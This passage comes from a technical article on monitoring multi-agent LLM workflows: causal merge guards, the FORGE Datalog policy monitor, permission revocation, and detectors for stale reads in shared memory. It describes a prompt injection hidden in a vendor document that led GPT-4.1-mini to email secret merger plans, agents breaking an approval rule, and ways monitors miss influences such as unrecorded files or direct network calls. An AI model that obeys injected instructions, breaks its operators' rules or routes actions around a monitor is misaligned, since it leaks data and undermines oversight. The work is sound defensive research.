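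A guard is either true or false because it selects one of two branches. *Three-Valued Asynchronous Distributed Runtime Verification* instead combines PT-DTL with the three verdicts used earlier.

### The merge guard

The Committer's rule can be written in the logic as four conditions, all of which must be true:

```
1.  @TestRunner(status = passed)
2.  @TestRunner.candidate = candidate
3.  @Security(status = cleared)
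4.  @Security.candidate = candidate
```

**Line 1** requires that the TestRunner's status was "passed" at its latest visible event. If no TestRunner event is visible yet, the condition is false.

**Line 2** compares the TestRunner's variable, on the left, with the Committer's variable of the same name, on the right. Suppose the TestRunner passes version 1 of a patch, and the Orchestrator then sends the Committer a revised version 2. Without line 2, the guard could be true because of the old result, and the Committer would merge untested code. In ZipperGen, a designer writes this condition as `At[TestRunner].candidate == Here.candidate`.

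**Lines 3 and 4** do the same for the security scan. Lines 2 and 4 both compare with the Committer's own candidate, so both results must be about the same version.

The comparison works only if every change to the code changes the candidate's identifier. A branch name such as "fix-login" stays the same when someone edits the branch, so it is safer to use a hash, which is a short code computed from the content.

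The guard can still give the wrong result if an agent updates its variables at different times. Suppose the TestRunner receives version 2 and stores it as its candidate while its status is still "passed" from version 1. If it now sends any message that reaches the Committer, lines 1 and 2 will both be true for a version the TestRunner has not tested. To prevent this, the TestRunner can keep the new version in a separate variable and set its candidate and status together when the tests finish.

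The negated condition ¬@TestRunner(status = failed) is true even when the Committer has received nothing from the TestRunner. A guard that uses it to mean "no failure so far" would therefore allow a merge before the tests had started. Requiring a visible pass avoids this problem.

The guard is also false when results are missing, even if nothing is wrong with the patch. In Bollig's example, the Committer rejects the candidate whenever the guard is false, so it could reject a good patch because a result was slow to arrive. To avoid this, a designer can put the decision in a loop where the Committer keeps receiving results until the guard is true or a reviewer reports a failure.

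### How the agents compute it

There is no central monitor. Each agent keeps:

- its vector clock;
- a table with the truth value of every part of the guard at each agent's latest visible event;
- a table with the variables that the guard reads from other agents, such as their candidates;
- its own current variables;
- the truth values from its own previous event, which it needs for "previous" and "since".

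Every message carries the sender's clock and both tables, including the control messages that ZipperGen adds. When an agent receives a message, it does the following:

1. For each agent B, it compares the message's counter for B with its own. If the message has the higher counter, it copies the entries about B from the message. Otherwise it keeps its own.
2. It updates its vector clock in the usual way and stores the content of the message in its own variables.
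3. It evaluates every part of the guard, starting with the smallest. For @B(φ), it looks up the value of φ in the table. For φ S ψ, the value is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the agent's previous event.
4. It records the results in the table as its own latest values.

When the agent acts locally, sends a message or makes a decision, it has nothing to copy, so it only advances its own counter, updates any variables that changed and evaluates the formulas.

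News can reach the Committer through another agent this way. Suppose the TestRunner sends "passed" to the Committer, then reruns the tests, finds a failure and reports it to the Security agent. Security then sends "cleared" to the Committer, and this message arrives before the delayed "passed". ZipperGen's channels allow this because they keep messages in order between the same two agents, but not across different pairs.

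The message from Security carries a TestRunner counter of 5 and a status that is no longer "passed". When the older message arrives with a counter of 3, the Committer keeps the newer entry, so the guard remains false. A simpler program that acted on the last test message it received would have merged the patch.

The method sends no extra messages. This keeps its overhead low, but the Committer's information is only as recent as the last message that carried it. Francalanza and colleagues describe a monitor by Mostafa and Bonakdarpour that adds its own messages. Extra messages would bring the Committer newer information, but some delay would remain.

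### The correctness theorem

Bollig proves that, immediately after an agent processes an event, the value it has computed for each formula is the value that the formula has at that event by definition. In symbols, for every event e of agent A and every formula φ:

val(φ) = 1 if and only if M, e ⊨ φ

Here val(φ) is the value that A computes, M is the execution, and the right-hand side means that φ is true at e in M. The guard is therefore sound and complete as a check on whether a decision fits the evidence received. The theorem holds without any limit on message delays.

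The proof takes the events in any order that respects causality and shows that each one leaves the tables correct if they were correct before:

- **If the event is not a receipt**, the only newly visible event is the event itself. The agent updates its own entries, and those about other agents stay correct.
- **If the event is a receipt**, the agent can now see everything it saw before and everything the sender saw when it sent the message. For any third agent C, each of these two views contains C's first few events, up to some point. One view must therefore contain the other, and the one with the higher counter for C is the larger. Its entries describe the latest visible event of C, so they are the right ones to keep.
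- **Once the tables are correct, so are the formulas.** Each operator gives the right value if its parts have the right values, so the result follows by working up from the smallest parts.

Bollig formalized the definitions and checked the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer verifies step by step. The theorem is about the algorithm, so it doesn't show that the Python code implements the algorithm correctly, that a designer has written the right guard, or that a test reported as "passed" was run properly.

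The theorem is also about the value of the guard in a single execution. The other agents follow the branch that the Committer chooses only if the projection is correct, and Bollig and colleagues also proved its correctness in Lean.

The algorithm assumes that messages arrive in order on each channel, along with their clocks and tables. This is easy to ensure inside one program. *Python DSL and runtime for structured multi-agent coordination*, the page for an early alpha release of ZipperGen, describes agents running as parallel threads connected by queues. Ensuring this would be harder with agents on different companies' servers. The tables also omit anything that agents pass to each other through an unrecorded file.

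The counters can grow without limit, and Bollig cites earlier results showing that a monitor with a fixed amount of memory can't always track the latest values exactly. This matters little in practice, because a run that ends produces a finite number of events.

### A failure in transit

Suppose the Orchestrator sends one candidate to all three other agents. The TestRunner runs the tests twice, and they pass the first time but fail the second. Both test runs use the same candidate, so lines 2 and 4 of the guard are true for as long as the Committer has both results. The clocks list the Orchestrator, TestRunner, Security agent and Committer in that order.

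| Event | What happens | Clock | TestRunner's actual status | Status known to the Committer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t2 | The tests pass | (1, 2, 0, 0) | Passed | None |
| t3 | TestRunner sends "passed" | (1, 3, 0, 0) | Passed | None |
| c2 | Committer receives "passed" | (1, 3, 0, 2) | Passed | Passed |
| c3 | Committer receives "cleared" | (1, 3, 3, 3) | Passed | Passed |
| t4 | The second test run fails | (1, 4, 0, 0) | Failed | Passed |
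| t5 | TestRunner sends "failed" | (1, 5, 0, 0) | Failed | Passed |
| c4 | Committer finds the guard true | (1, 3, 3, 4) | Failed | Passed |
| c5 | Committer merges | (1, 3, 3, 5) | Failed | Passed |
| c6 | Committer receives "failed" | (1, 5, 3, 6) | Failed | Failed |

The guard is true at c4, and the merge goes ahead even though the tests have already failed. The monitor is still correct, because the Committer's clock at c4 counts three TestRunner events, and the status at the third was "passed". The failure, t4, is concurrent with the decision.

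A better guard would not help, because the Committer has the same information at c4 whether the second run passed or failed. Any guard that blocked this merge would also block the merge when the second run passed.

Someone who later reads a log in real-time order will find "failed" listed above "merged" and may conclude that the Committer broke the rule. Whether it did depends on which of two properties the rule expresses:

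- **The decision fits the evidence received.** The Committer can check this when it decides. An auditor can check it again afterwards if the events and their clocks were recorded.
- **The tests are passing when the merge happens.** The Committer can't check this, because the TestRunner's status can change without its knowledge. An auditor may be able to check it later using synchronized clocks, provided that the failure and the merge are further apart than the clock error, but the merge will already have happened.

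Chandy and Misra, in *How Processes Learn*, study the minimum information flow a process needs to determine a fact about the rest of the system. A report about the past is never enough to establish a fact that can change at any time. The Committer also needs some assurance that the fact has not changed since.

### Making sure that the tests are still passing

The Committer could query the TestRunner again just before merging. A reply of "still passing" would show that the tests were passing at some moment after the Committer sent the query, but they could fail while the reply is in transit.

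**A lock** removes the uncertainty by stopping the status from changing:

1. The Committer asks the TestRunner to lock its status.
2. The TestRunner finishes any test run in progress, locks its status and sends it to the Committer.
3. The Committer evaluates the guard and merges if it is true.
4. The Committer tells the TestRunner to release the lock.

The status can't change between steps 2 and 4, so if it was "passed" in the reply, it is still "passed" at the merge. However, the Committer has to wait for a reply, and the TestRunner can't publish new results until the Committer releases the lock. If the Committer crashes while holding the lock, the TestRunner may wait forever. A lock that expires at a set time avoids this, but it is safe only if the agents' clocks agree closely enough and the merge finishes before the lock expires.

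With **an acknowledgement**, the TestRunner waits instead of the Committer. Before the TestRunner changes its status from "passed" to "failed", it notifies the Committer and waits for a reply. The Committer finishes any merge it has already started, stops making new ones and then acknowledges the notice. Until it receives a notice, the Committer can merge without checking with the TestRunner, because the status can't change until the Committer acknowledges. This suits a pipeline with many merges and few failures. If there are several Committers, the TestRunner has to wait for all of them.

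Both methods control the TestRunner's recorded status but don't improve the code. If the second test run fails because of a bug, the bug was already there when the first run passed. With an acknowledgement, the TestRunner may already have a failing result while its official status is still "passed". To prevent this, the lock above waits for test runs in progress, which ensures that no finished run has failed at the time of the merge. That is closer to what an overseer wants.

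Making test results final may be simpler. The TestRunner could finish all its runs for a candidate, publish one result, and never revise it. "This candidate passed" would then be a stable property, so an old message would be as reliable as a new one. Any change to the code would create a new candidate, which would need its own result. Security clearances are harder to make final, because someone may later discover a vulnerability in code that has not changed.

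If a merge is easy to undo, the Committer can also rely on the guard and reverse the merge when it receives the failure at c6. This is a poor substitute if the merged code goes straight into production.

### Cost, and guards written by a coding agent

Bollig measured the merge guard's overhead at about 0.05 to 0.07 ms per event and 1.2 KB per message. An agent's step can easily take five seconds, about 70,000 times as long as the monitor's work on an event, so the delay is negligible.

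The size of each table of truth values is the number of agents multiplied by the number of parts in the guard. The four-line guard above has nine parts, counting each condition, the formulas inside lines 1 and 3, and the three uses of "and". With four agents, each table has room for 36 entries. If a Committer had to check 20 reviewers in the same way, each with its own status condition, there would be 22 agents and 99 parts, so each table would have room for 2,178 entries. Ten times as many reviewers would make the table about 60 times as large, and every message would have to carry it. This is still manageable because the entries are only truth values, but a large pipeline would benefit from leaving out entries that no later guard can use.

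These measurements cover the monitor's overhead, not how often a Committer would merge a patch while a failure report was in transit. That frequency depends on how long messages take and how often agents revise their results, so it would have to be measured in real pipelines.

Bollig also ran a small test in which a coding agent wrote such guards, and leaves a fuller study of generating them from ordinary language to future work. The correctness theorem does not help if the agent writes the wrong guard. If it left out line 2, for example, the monitor would evaluate the remaining three conditions correctly and still let the Committer merge an untested version. A designer could catch this mistake by running the workflow with a test pass for version 1 and a candidate now at version 2, and checking that the Committer does not merge.

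## Blocking data leaks with a record of what influenced each action

The Committer's merge guard looks up a few named values in the causal past. A monitor that stops data leaks must search all of it, because a secret may pass through several agents before one of them puts it in an email. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that does this search before each action takes effect.

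In one of its tests, a user asks an assistant to summarize the conflicts of interest of a vendor, XYZ Corp. An attacker has added a fake system update to the end of the vendor's document, instructing the assistant to send the company's top-secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data that an agent reads.

FORGE tracks which events could have influenced an outgoing email and doesn't try to recognize the merger plans in its text. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that agents routinely paraphrase, summarize or translate what they read, so searching emails for passages from the plans would miss leaks that use different words.

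### The event graph

FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results as events. It draws an edge from one event to another if the second may depend on the first. A language model's response gets an edge from every message in the prompt. A tool's result gets an edge from the call and from any message the tool read.

The graph treats every part of the prompt as an influence on the response, because the model may have ignored most of the prompt but an outside observer can't tell which parts had an effect. This is the stricter condition mentioned earlier as a substitute for non-interference.

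The graph has fewer links than Lamport's causal order, in which each of an agent's events precedes all of its later ones. An agent that restarts with an empty prompt has no edges from its earlier work, as long as no unrecorded memory carries anything over. In FORGE, an action's causal past is the set of events with a path to it in the graph.

The test used a single assistant. Suppose instead that three agents share the job. A Researcher reads the vendor's document, an Analyst checks it against the merger plans, and a Writer receives both reports.

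| No. | Event | Edges from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for the summary | – |
| 2 | Researcher reads the vendor's document (untrusted) | 1 |
| 3 | Analyst reads the merger plans (secret) | 1 |
| 4 | Researcher reports to the Writer, repeating the hidden instructions | 1, 2 |
| 5 | Analyst reports to the Writer | 1, 3 |
| 6 | Writer proposes an email to the outside address | 4, 5 |

The Writer has opened neither file, but paths lead from both of them to its email.

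### The rules

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language of if-then statements. The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". In simplified form, the rules for this example are:

```
Tainted(e)   :- Untrusted(e).
Tainted(e)   :- Edge(d, e), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- Secret(e).
HasSecret(e) :- Edge(d, e), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalEmail(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Event 2 is tainted because it is untrusted. The second line passes the taint along the edges to event 4 and from there to event 6. The next two lines carry the secret from event 3 through event 5 to event 6 in the same way. The email is now both tainted and secret, so the last line blocks it.

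The second and fourth lines are recursive, meaning they can take their own conclusions as input, so they work for chains of any length. Even with recursion, Datalog guarantees an answer in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

The last line requires both conditions because each is common in legitimate work. An email based only on the vendor's document reveals nothing confidential, and one that contains a secret but has no untrusted influence may be what the user asked for.

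The rules depend on correct labels for the original files. In the test, the file system assigned each file a security level. *SafeFlow* (2026) also carries taint along the edges between agents, but a language model assigns the initial labels and reconstructs the context. Its rules are deterministic given those records, so a wrong label consistently produces a wrong verdict.

### How FORGE decides

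When the Writer proposes the email, the following happens:

1. A wrapper around the agent's tool functions intercepts the call before it runs.
2. A recording service registers the events that the call depends on in a central graph. Every update to the graph has a sequence number.
3. The wrapper asks the monitor for a verdict and includes the number at which the action's causal past was complete.
4. The monitor has several workers, each with its own copy of the graph. The worker that receives the query waits until its copy has reached that number.
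5. The worker verifies the agent's identity and evaluates the rules.
6. If the rules permit the email, the wrapper sends it and the service records the result. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and may try something else.

In this case, the explanation is that the action depends on both external and sensitive data, and the suggestion is not to email external addresses.

### The wait in step 4

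Suppose the table's event numbers are also the sequence numbers, and the worker's copy ends at event 4. The copy contains the path from the vendor's document but not the one from the Analyst's report, so the email appears tainted but free of secrets. If the worker decided at this point, it would let the email leak the merger plans. Because the query carries the number 6, the worker waits for events 5 and 6, finds the missing path and blocks the email.

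This fully solves the problem of late events, as long as the service registers each event before anyone can use it. FORGE's wrappers are designed to do this by finishing registration before the recorded function returns. The Analyst's report is therefore in the central graph before the Writer can read it. By the time the Writer proposes its email, the central graph contains everything in the email's past, and the worker only has to wait for its own copy to catch up.

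Babaoğlu and Marzullo's monitor used vector clocks to hold back events whose predecessors had not arrived. FORGE holds back the action itself, and it can use a single number instead of a vector clock because one service numbers every event. But every agent has to reach that service at every step. The worker may also have to wait for unrelated events with lower numbers. If the updates stop arriving, the email stays on hold indefinitely, even if it is harmless.

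Palumbo and colleagues identify a case where the wait can fail. A recorded function may start several tasks at once, and those tasks may send messages that no wrapper records individually. Another agent can then act on such a message before the service has registered it. The worker waits for the number it was given, but the graph at that number is incomplete.

### A permission withdrawn at the same time

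Suppose a manager has approved sending the merger plans to an outside law firm, but withdraws the approval while the Writer is preparing the email. If news of the withdrawal hasn't reached the Writer, the withdrawal is concurrent with the email, so it isn't in the email's causal past. The worker can wait for the whole causal past and still permit the email. The same problem occurred when the Committer merged the patch while news of the test failure was still in transit.

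*Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (Jacob, Stuber and Hartenstein, 2026) compares two ways to decide whether an action was authorized. If the decision uses only the action's causal past, it never changes, because that past is fixed. If it also uses concurrent events, a revocation can cancel actions concurrent with it, but any decision may change when another revocation arrives.

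They argue that revocations must affect concurrent actions, because otherwise a malicious participant could omit a revocation from the past it claims for a new action. FORGE is less exposed to this because its trusted service writes the graph and the agents can't edit it. But a revocation will also be missing from an action's past if the agent taking the action is honest and hasn't heard of it.

A system for shared documents can revert an unauthorized edit afterwards, but this approach doesn't work for an email that an outsider has already read. In *GUARDTs*, Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues (2026) chose not to delay each edit until no concurrent revocation was possible, because users could not then work offline. Their system applies an edit if it has no record of a revocation, and reverts the edit if it later receives a concurrent one. In their example, Alice cancels the access of a stolen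 tablet. An edit she had already seen stays in the document, while an edit concurrent with the cancellation is removed.

For emails, it is safer to keep permissions in one place and look them up just before an action runs. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) do this in *DelegateGuard*, a monitor for agents that delegate tasks to each other. Each agent's permission derives from its superior's, and revoking a permission also revokes everything derived from it. This stops a worker agent from acting if it resumes after someone has cancelled its task. In five tests of this situation, DelegateGuard blocked all five actions, while a fixed list of permitted destinations blocked none.

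If the permissions are stored in several copies, the lookup also has to use a recent copy. Google's permission service, which Pang, Caceres and colleagues describe in *Zanzibar*, respects the causal order of users' actions. A program that uses the service can also require later checks to use data at least as recent as a particular change, such as removing someone from a group, but only if the program knows about that change. A revocation can still arrive after the check and before the email is sent, unless the system prevents permission changes during that interval.

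### An influence that nobody recorded

Like vector clocks, FORGE's graph misses any influence that passes through an unrecorded file. If the Analyst gives the Writer its notes through such a file, the worker still stops waiting on time, and nothing indicates that the graph is missing a path. FORGE records tool calls and requests made through common web libraries, but Palumbo and colleagues give no guarantee for code that opens a network connection directly.

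They found such a hidden channel in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that talks to different people but keeps one shared memory. Health details from a private conversation could surface when the user's manager asked about scheduling. They removed the channel by splitting the assistant into four agents with separate memories, which can query each other only through a tool that FORGE controls. The rules allow queries in four of the 12 possible directions between agents.

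### How missing facts affect different rules

An incomplete graph may or may not cause a leak, depending on whether a rule blocks an action because something bad is present or because an approval is absent. Palumbo and colleagues don't give the following analysis, but it follows from the form of their rules.

Let G be the complete graph of a run and H the part of it that the monitor holds.

A leak rule blocks an action if the recorded graph H contains paths to it from both untrusted data and a secret. Any path in H is also in G, the graph of actual influences, so every block is justified. But H may be missing part of a path in G, and the monitor then misses the violation. Kekatos and colleagues' proof about lost events uses the same reasoning.

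**An approval rule** blocks an action unless H contains an approval that leads to it. Datalog treats whatever it can't derive as false, so an approval missing from H counts as never given. If G contains no such approval, neither does H, so the monitor blocks every violation. But if someone approved the action and H lacks the approval, the monitor raises a false alarm.

False edges, which link events that had no influence on each other, have the opposite effects:

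| Defect in the graph | Leak rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing event or edge | Missed violations | False alarms |
| False edge | False alarms | Missed violations |

Only one of the two possible verdicts under each rule therefore requires the wait. If the worker finds both paths before its copy has caught up, it can block the email at once, because no later event will remove them. It has to wait only before allowing the email. Under an approval rule, the worker can accept an approval as soon as it finds one, but has to wait before concluding that there is none. The verdicts that can be given early are the monotone ones, in the terms of the CALM theorem.

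Many practical rules combine the two forms. In one test of FORGE, a coding agent may not publish its code if any recent edit was not followed by a passing security scan. If the graph is missing an edit, the agent can publish unscanned code. If the graph is missing a scan, the monitor blocks properly checked code. A rule that requires an approval "that nobody has revoked" also combines them, because a missing approval causes a false alarm while a missing revocation lets a forbidden action through.

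### The guarantee and the price of extra edges

FORGE guarantees that no action that violates the policy will run, whatever the language models output, under two conditions:

- **Complete mediation:** every action passes through the monitor before it takes effect.
- **Faithful observation:** when the monitor gives its verdict, the graph correctly represents every event and dependency that matters to the rules.

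The argument relies on complete mediation, which means that an action runs only if the monitor has permitted it, and on faithful observation, which means that the monitor applied the rules to everything relevant. Faithful observation fails if the agents have an unrecorded shared folder, and complete mediation fails if one of them can send email through a direct network connection.

For leak rules, the graph can safely contain more edges than there were real influences, because extra edges can only add blocks. But unnecessary blocks can accumulate, because taint rarely goes away. FORGE records each message from a user as depending on the last message the user saw, although the user may have ignored it. Under the simple rules above, one tainted answer therefore taints the user's next request and everything that follows from it.

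Extra edges are dangerous for approval rules. Palumbo and colleagues' policy for airline bookings accepts a customer's confirmation from anywhere in the causal past and doesn't tie it to a particular reservation, so a "yes" to one change could count as consent to another. A stricter rule for their drug-research agents accepts an approval only within the session in which the agent received it.

The guarantee also depends on the policy being correct. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written rules into Datalog five times, and tested each translation in 15 trials. Success rates ranged from 67% to 100%, while a policy people wrote with a model's help succeeded in all 15. Seven of the eight failures were cancellations that the translated rules wrongly blocked. The runs used to check the translations included no cancellation that should have been allowed, so rules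 that wrongly blocked cancellations looked correct.

Checking permissions alone cannot stop some leaks. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this for any monitor that ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends. If the agent is allowed to post public comments, such a monitor cannot distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains a secret, so it has to permit both. In their simulated workflows, DelegateGuard reduced the share of attacks that leaked data from 73% to 20%, and all the remaining leaks were in public code-review comments. A filter that blocked every message containing the secret stopped all leaks, but it allowed only 20% of legitimate tasks to be completed.

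### Experiments with FORGE

Palumbo and colleagues ran the vendor-document attack five times without FORGE, using GPT-4.1-mini as the assistant. The assistant sent the merger plans to the attacker every time, although its instructions forbade this. With FORGE enforcing rules like those above, the assistant tried to send six external emails over five trials, and FORGE blocked them all. In every trial, the assistant also completed a legitimate task, emailing a summary of a secret report to a colleague with clearance.

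Five trials without a leak are weak evidence on their own, because they are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true leak rate as high as 45%. The case for FORGE rests mainly on the argument from the two conditions, and the trials check that the program implements it.

**MALADE** is a system of five agents that looks for links between types of drugs and health problems. In each new session, the agent that queries a government drug database must first get a supervisor's approval. This policy tests whether FORGE can enforce an approval rule across several agents, rather than whether it can stop a leak. The test used GPT-4.1 and had 15 trials, five for each of three questions. Without FORGE, the agents broke the rule in all 15 trials, making 40 unauthorized queries in total. With FORGE, they made none, because the monitor blocked 40 attempts and the agent then obtained approval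 each time. The system answered correctly in all 15 trials, both with and without FORGE.

**τ²-Bench**, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, provided much more data, with 1,968 trials in each condition across three models. FORGE blocked at least one action in 68 of the 600 airline trials and 131 of the 1,368 shop trials. With FORGE, the share of successful trials rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. One plausible reason is that agents can correct an action when told why it broke a rule. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with FORGE in both settings.

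These success rates are a poor measure of compliance. In 17 shop trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the rules forbid, and 13 of those trials still received full marks.

**AgentDojo** tests agents on everyday tasks while hidden instructions in tool results try to redirect them. Each configuration went through 97 tasks without attacks and 949 attacked runs, five times over, with GPT-4o. The following results all include a simple built-in defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results:

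| Additional defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
| A model preselects the allowed tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.40 s |
| FORGE, rules for each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |
| FORGE, FIDES rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that FIDES, an earlier defence, labels data by confidentiality and integrity and enforces the labels while the agent runs. Its rules block any consequential action once untrusted content has entered the agent's context, and the agent completes only a third of its tasks as a result. Palumbo and colleagues' rules depend instead on where each argument of an action came from. They can permit an email to an address that the user supplied, even if the agent has also read an untrusted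 web page. With these rules, the agent completes nearly twice as many tasks as under FIDES, but still 21 percentage points fewer than with the built-in defence alone. That is a large loss for an office assistant but may be acceptable for an agent with access to merger plans.

The remaining 0.9% is 43 of 4,745 attacked runs. In 33 of them, the benchmark counted the attack as successful because the agent attempted the attacker's actions, although FORGE blocked all of those actions. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final reply to the user. FORGE didn't check final replies in this test, so these are failures of complete mediation. The test used one of the benchmark's standard attacks, and an attacker who knew FORGE's rules might do better.

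**The delay** from the verdicts is small. With 32 agents working at once, the monitor took a median of 0.19 ms per decision, including the wait for its copy of the graph. Most of the extra time comes from what agents do after a block. In MALADE, where they had to get approval and retry, the mean trial time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. The vendor-document scenarios took 11.1 seconds instead of 5.3, while the mean time in τ²-Bench changed by less than 7%. None of these experiments deliberately delayed updates to the graph, so the wait could be much longer if a slow or unreliable network connects the agents to the monitor.

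## Lost updates and stale reads in the agents' shared memory

FORGE records which events could have influenced an action, but not whether the information behind it was still current. An agent may read a value from shared memory and then spend half a minute writing an answer based on it. If another agent changes the value in the meantime, the first agent acts on an outdated value. It may also overwrite the other agent's work, which is called a lost update.

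Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, observed such conflicts in teams of up to five agents that wrote code in a shared folder. Each team had to write 20 Python functions, each in its own file. In one experiment, a program assigned the functions in advance. In the other, the agents chose their own work as they went along, and three kinds of conflict appeared:

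- Two or more agents edited the same file at the same time.
- An agent replaced a file that a teammate had written in an earlier round.
- An agent started on a function before the functions it depended on existed.

In one run, all three agents claimed the same first task in the same round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three.

The self-coordinating teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with preassigned work. They were also slower, with a median speed of 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for the preassigned teams.

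These conflicts occurred even though a lock allowed only one agent at a time to write to a file. All agents in a round generated their answers at the same time, so none could take account of what the others were writing. A lock that covers only the moment of writing can't prevent an agent from saving text based on an older version of the file.

It is unclear how many of the extra failures came from conflicts. The program that assigned work in advance also gave each chain of dependent functions to a single agent, so the teams with preassigned work had less need to coordinate.

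### Reading, generating and writing

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives a formal model of these problems. The agents share a memory made up of cells, each of which holds a value, and a registry of the tools they can use. Every operation has three phases:

1. **Read.** The agent reads some cells. The log records which ones, their values and the tools available at that moment.
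2. **Generate.** The model writes its answer, which can take seconds or minutes. Other agents can change the cells during this time.
3. **Write.** All of the operation's changes to the memory take effect at once, and the log records them.

The model has no physical clock. The time of an event is its position in a single log to which agents can only add.

Khan gives the example of a travel booking. A flight agent reads that the trip starts on 14 June and begins to draft a reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books a flight for 14 June, which is the wrong date, even though no component has failed.

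Khan calls this stale generation. It occurs when agents A and B both use the same cell and the log shows:

```
A's read  <  B's write  <  A's write
value A read  ≠  value B wrote
```

The example meets the definition because A reads 14 June at time 0, B writes 21 June at time 1, and A writes at time 2. The definition also covers a harmless case. If the user changes the date to 21 June and back to 14 June before the booking, the flight is on the right date, but the first change still meets the condition.

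The same trip can illustrate the other four anomalies that Khan defines:

| Anomaly | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom tool | The flight agent plans to use a booking tool, but an administrator removes it before the agent calls it | The tool was in the registry at the read but not at the write |
| Causal cascade | The hotel agent reads 21 June and books a room. The system then undoes the change of date but keeps the booking | The system undid one operation but kept another that depended on it |
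| Reordered tool effects | The flight agent issues a booking for the new flight and then a cancellation of the old one, but the cancellation takes effect first | The same actions took effect in a different order from the one in which the agent issued them |
| Split view | The memory has two copies. The flight agent reads 14 June from one, and the hotel agent reads 21 June from the other | Reads of one cell from different copies gave different values |

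Databases have similar anomalies, but they can usually undo a faulty transaction. If the cancellation takes effect first and the new flight then sells out, the traveller has no flight, and undoing changes in the shared memory won't restore the old booking.

Split view can't occur in the main model, which has only one copy of the memory. Khan treats it separately and proves that two reads of the primary copy at the same version always agree. Split view arises when an agent reads from a secondary copy that has fallen behind.

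### Why a snapshot does not prevent a stale write

Reading from a consistent snapshot does not prevent an agent from acting on stale data. If the flight agent reads the date, the budget and the passenger list from one snapshot, the three values fit together and were correct when it read them, but any of them can change before the agent writes. In the example, the agent read the correct date, 14 June, at time 0, but that date was stale when it booked the flight at time 2.

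Khan confirmed this with a model checker, a program that searches all possible runs of a small system. The checker found a five-state run in which stale generation occurs even though every read matches the memory at the time.

Preventing the anomaly requires a condition that lasts until the write. Khan proves that in any run without stale generation, each operation either kept the cells it read unchanged until its write, or read only values that agree with whatever other agents wrote in between. There are two common ways to ensure this:

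- **Lock before reading.** The agent locks the cells it needs and releases them after its write. Other agents can't use them in the meantime.
- **Check before writing.** The agent works without a lock. When it tries to write, the system checks whether any cell it read has changed. If so, the system rejects the write, and the agent has to start again with the new values.

### What the detectors guarantee

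Khan wrote detectors for all the anomalies except split view and proved them correct with Verus, a tool that checks whether a Rust program meets its specification. The detector for stale generation checks every pair of operations in the log and every cell the two share. It is sound and complete, meaning that it reports the anomaly if and only if the log contains a pair that meets the definition. The detectors for phantom tools and reordered effects are also sound and complete.

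The detector for causal cascades is less exact. An ordinary log may not record which operations the system undid or which ones depended on them, so the detector looks for an agent that read a value with no recorded write. A read of an undone change fits this pattern if the undone write no longer counts and no other operation wrote the same value. A read of an initial value that was in the memory before the log began also fits. The proof shows that the detector finds every read of this kind, but not that each one comes from a cascade.

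These are guarantees about the log. Whether they hold for the pipeline depends on how the log came about.

The log must show the true order of events. If the agents keep separate logs and inaccurate clocks reverse the order of the date change and the booking, the detector misses the stale generation or raises a false alarm. If the monitor had only vector clocks and the agents exchanged no messages, it could conclude only that stale generation possibly occurred.

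Missing entries can hide stale generation, and can hide leaks from FORGE, but they can't cause false alarms in either case. For the cascade detector they can do both, because it may treat a value as unexplained when the entry for its write is missing.

**The log must contain every read.** It can miss one when the agent uses an unrecorded file or takes the date from its conversation history instead of reading it again. Recording everything in the prompt as a read would cover the history but, like FORGE's extra edges, would cause unnecessary alarms.

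Outputs are treated as deterministic, although those of most deployed language models are not. The proofs don't use this assumption because they concern only what the log contains, but it affects what a detection means. A model that had read the new value might have given the same answer, in which case the old value did no harm.

Khan measured how often the old value made a difference by giving agents the same prompt again with the new value. In a controlled task in which the agent had to set the priority of a support ticket, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In recorded runs, the result depended on the agent's role:

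| Agent | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Reviewer who assesses a document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer who resolves a ticket | 18 of 33 |
| Editor who writes a definition | 0 of 100 |

In all of these recorded cases, the agent read a cell before anyone had written to it. The reviewer needs the document, so an empty cell makes its review useless, but the editor can write a definition without reading anything. Khan suggests that a system could use such rates to decide which detections to act on, without changing the detector.

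### How often stale generation occurs

Khan ran three workloads 100 times each with GPT-4o. Stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of runs.

- **1%:** A planner writes a plan, and an executor then carries it out. The two agents work strictly one after the other.
- **35%:** One agent reports a problem, a second sets its priority and a third resolves it. Their work partly overlaps.
- **100%:** An editor and a reviewer both read the same document before either of them writes.

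Khan designed the first and last workloads to be extremes, so these figures show that the detector can tell the cases apart, but they don't measure how common the problem is in practice.

Two further tests suggest that stale generation depends mostly on how a pipeline is built. Khan built six scenarios in the style of published examples for agent frameworks and ran each 100 times. Stale generation occurred in 90 runs of the one scenario with a shared workspace and in no runs of the other five. Khan also searched a public collection of 1,242 recorded agent runs, 600 of which could be converted to the required format. The detector found no stale generation in those 600, mainly because few had agents reading and writing the same memory. Pipelines in which agents only exchange messages may therefore never have the problem, while those with a shared workspace may have it in most runs.

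### The cost of prevention

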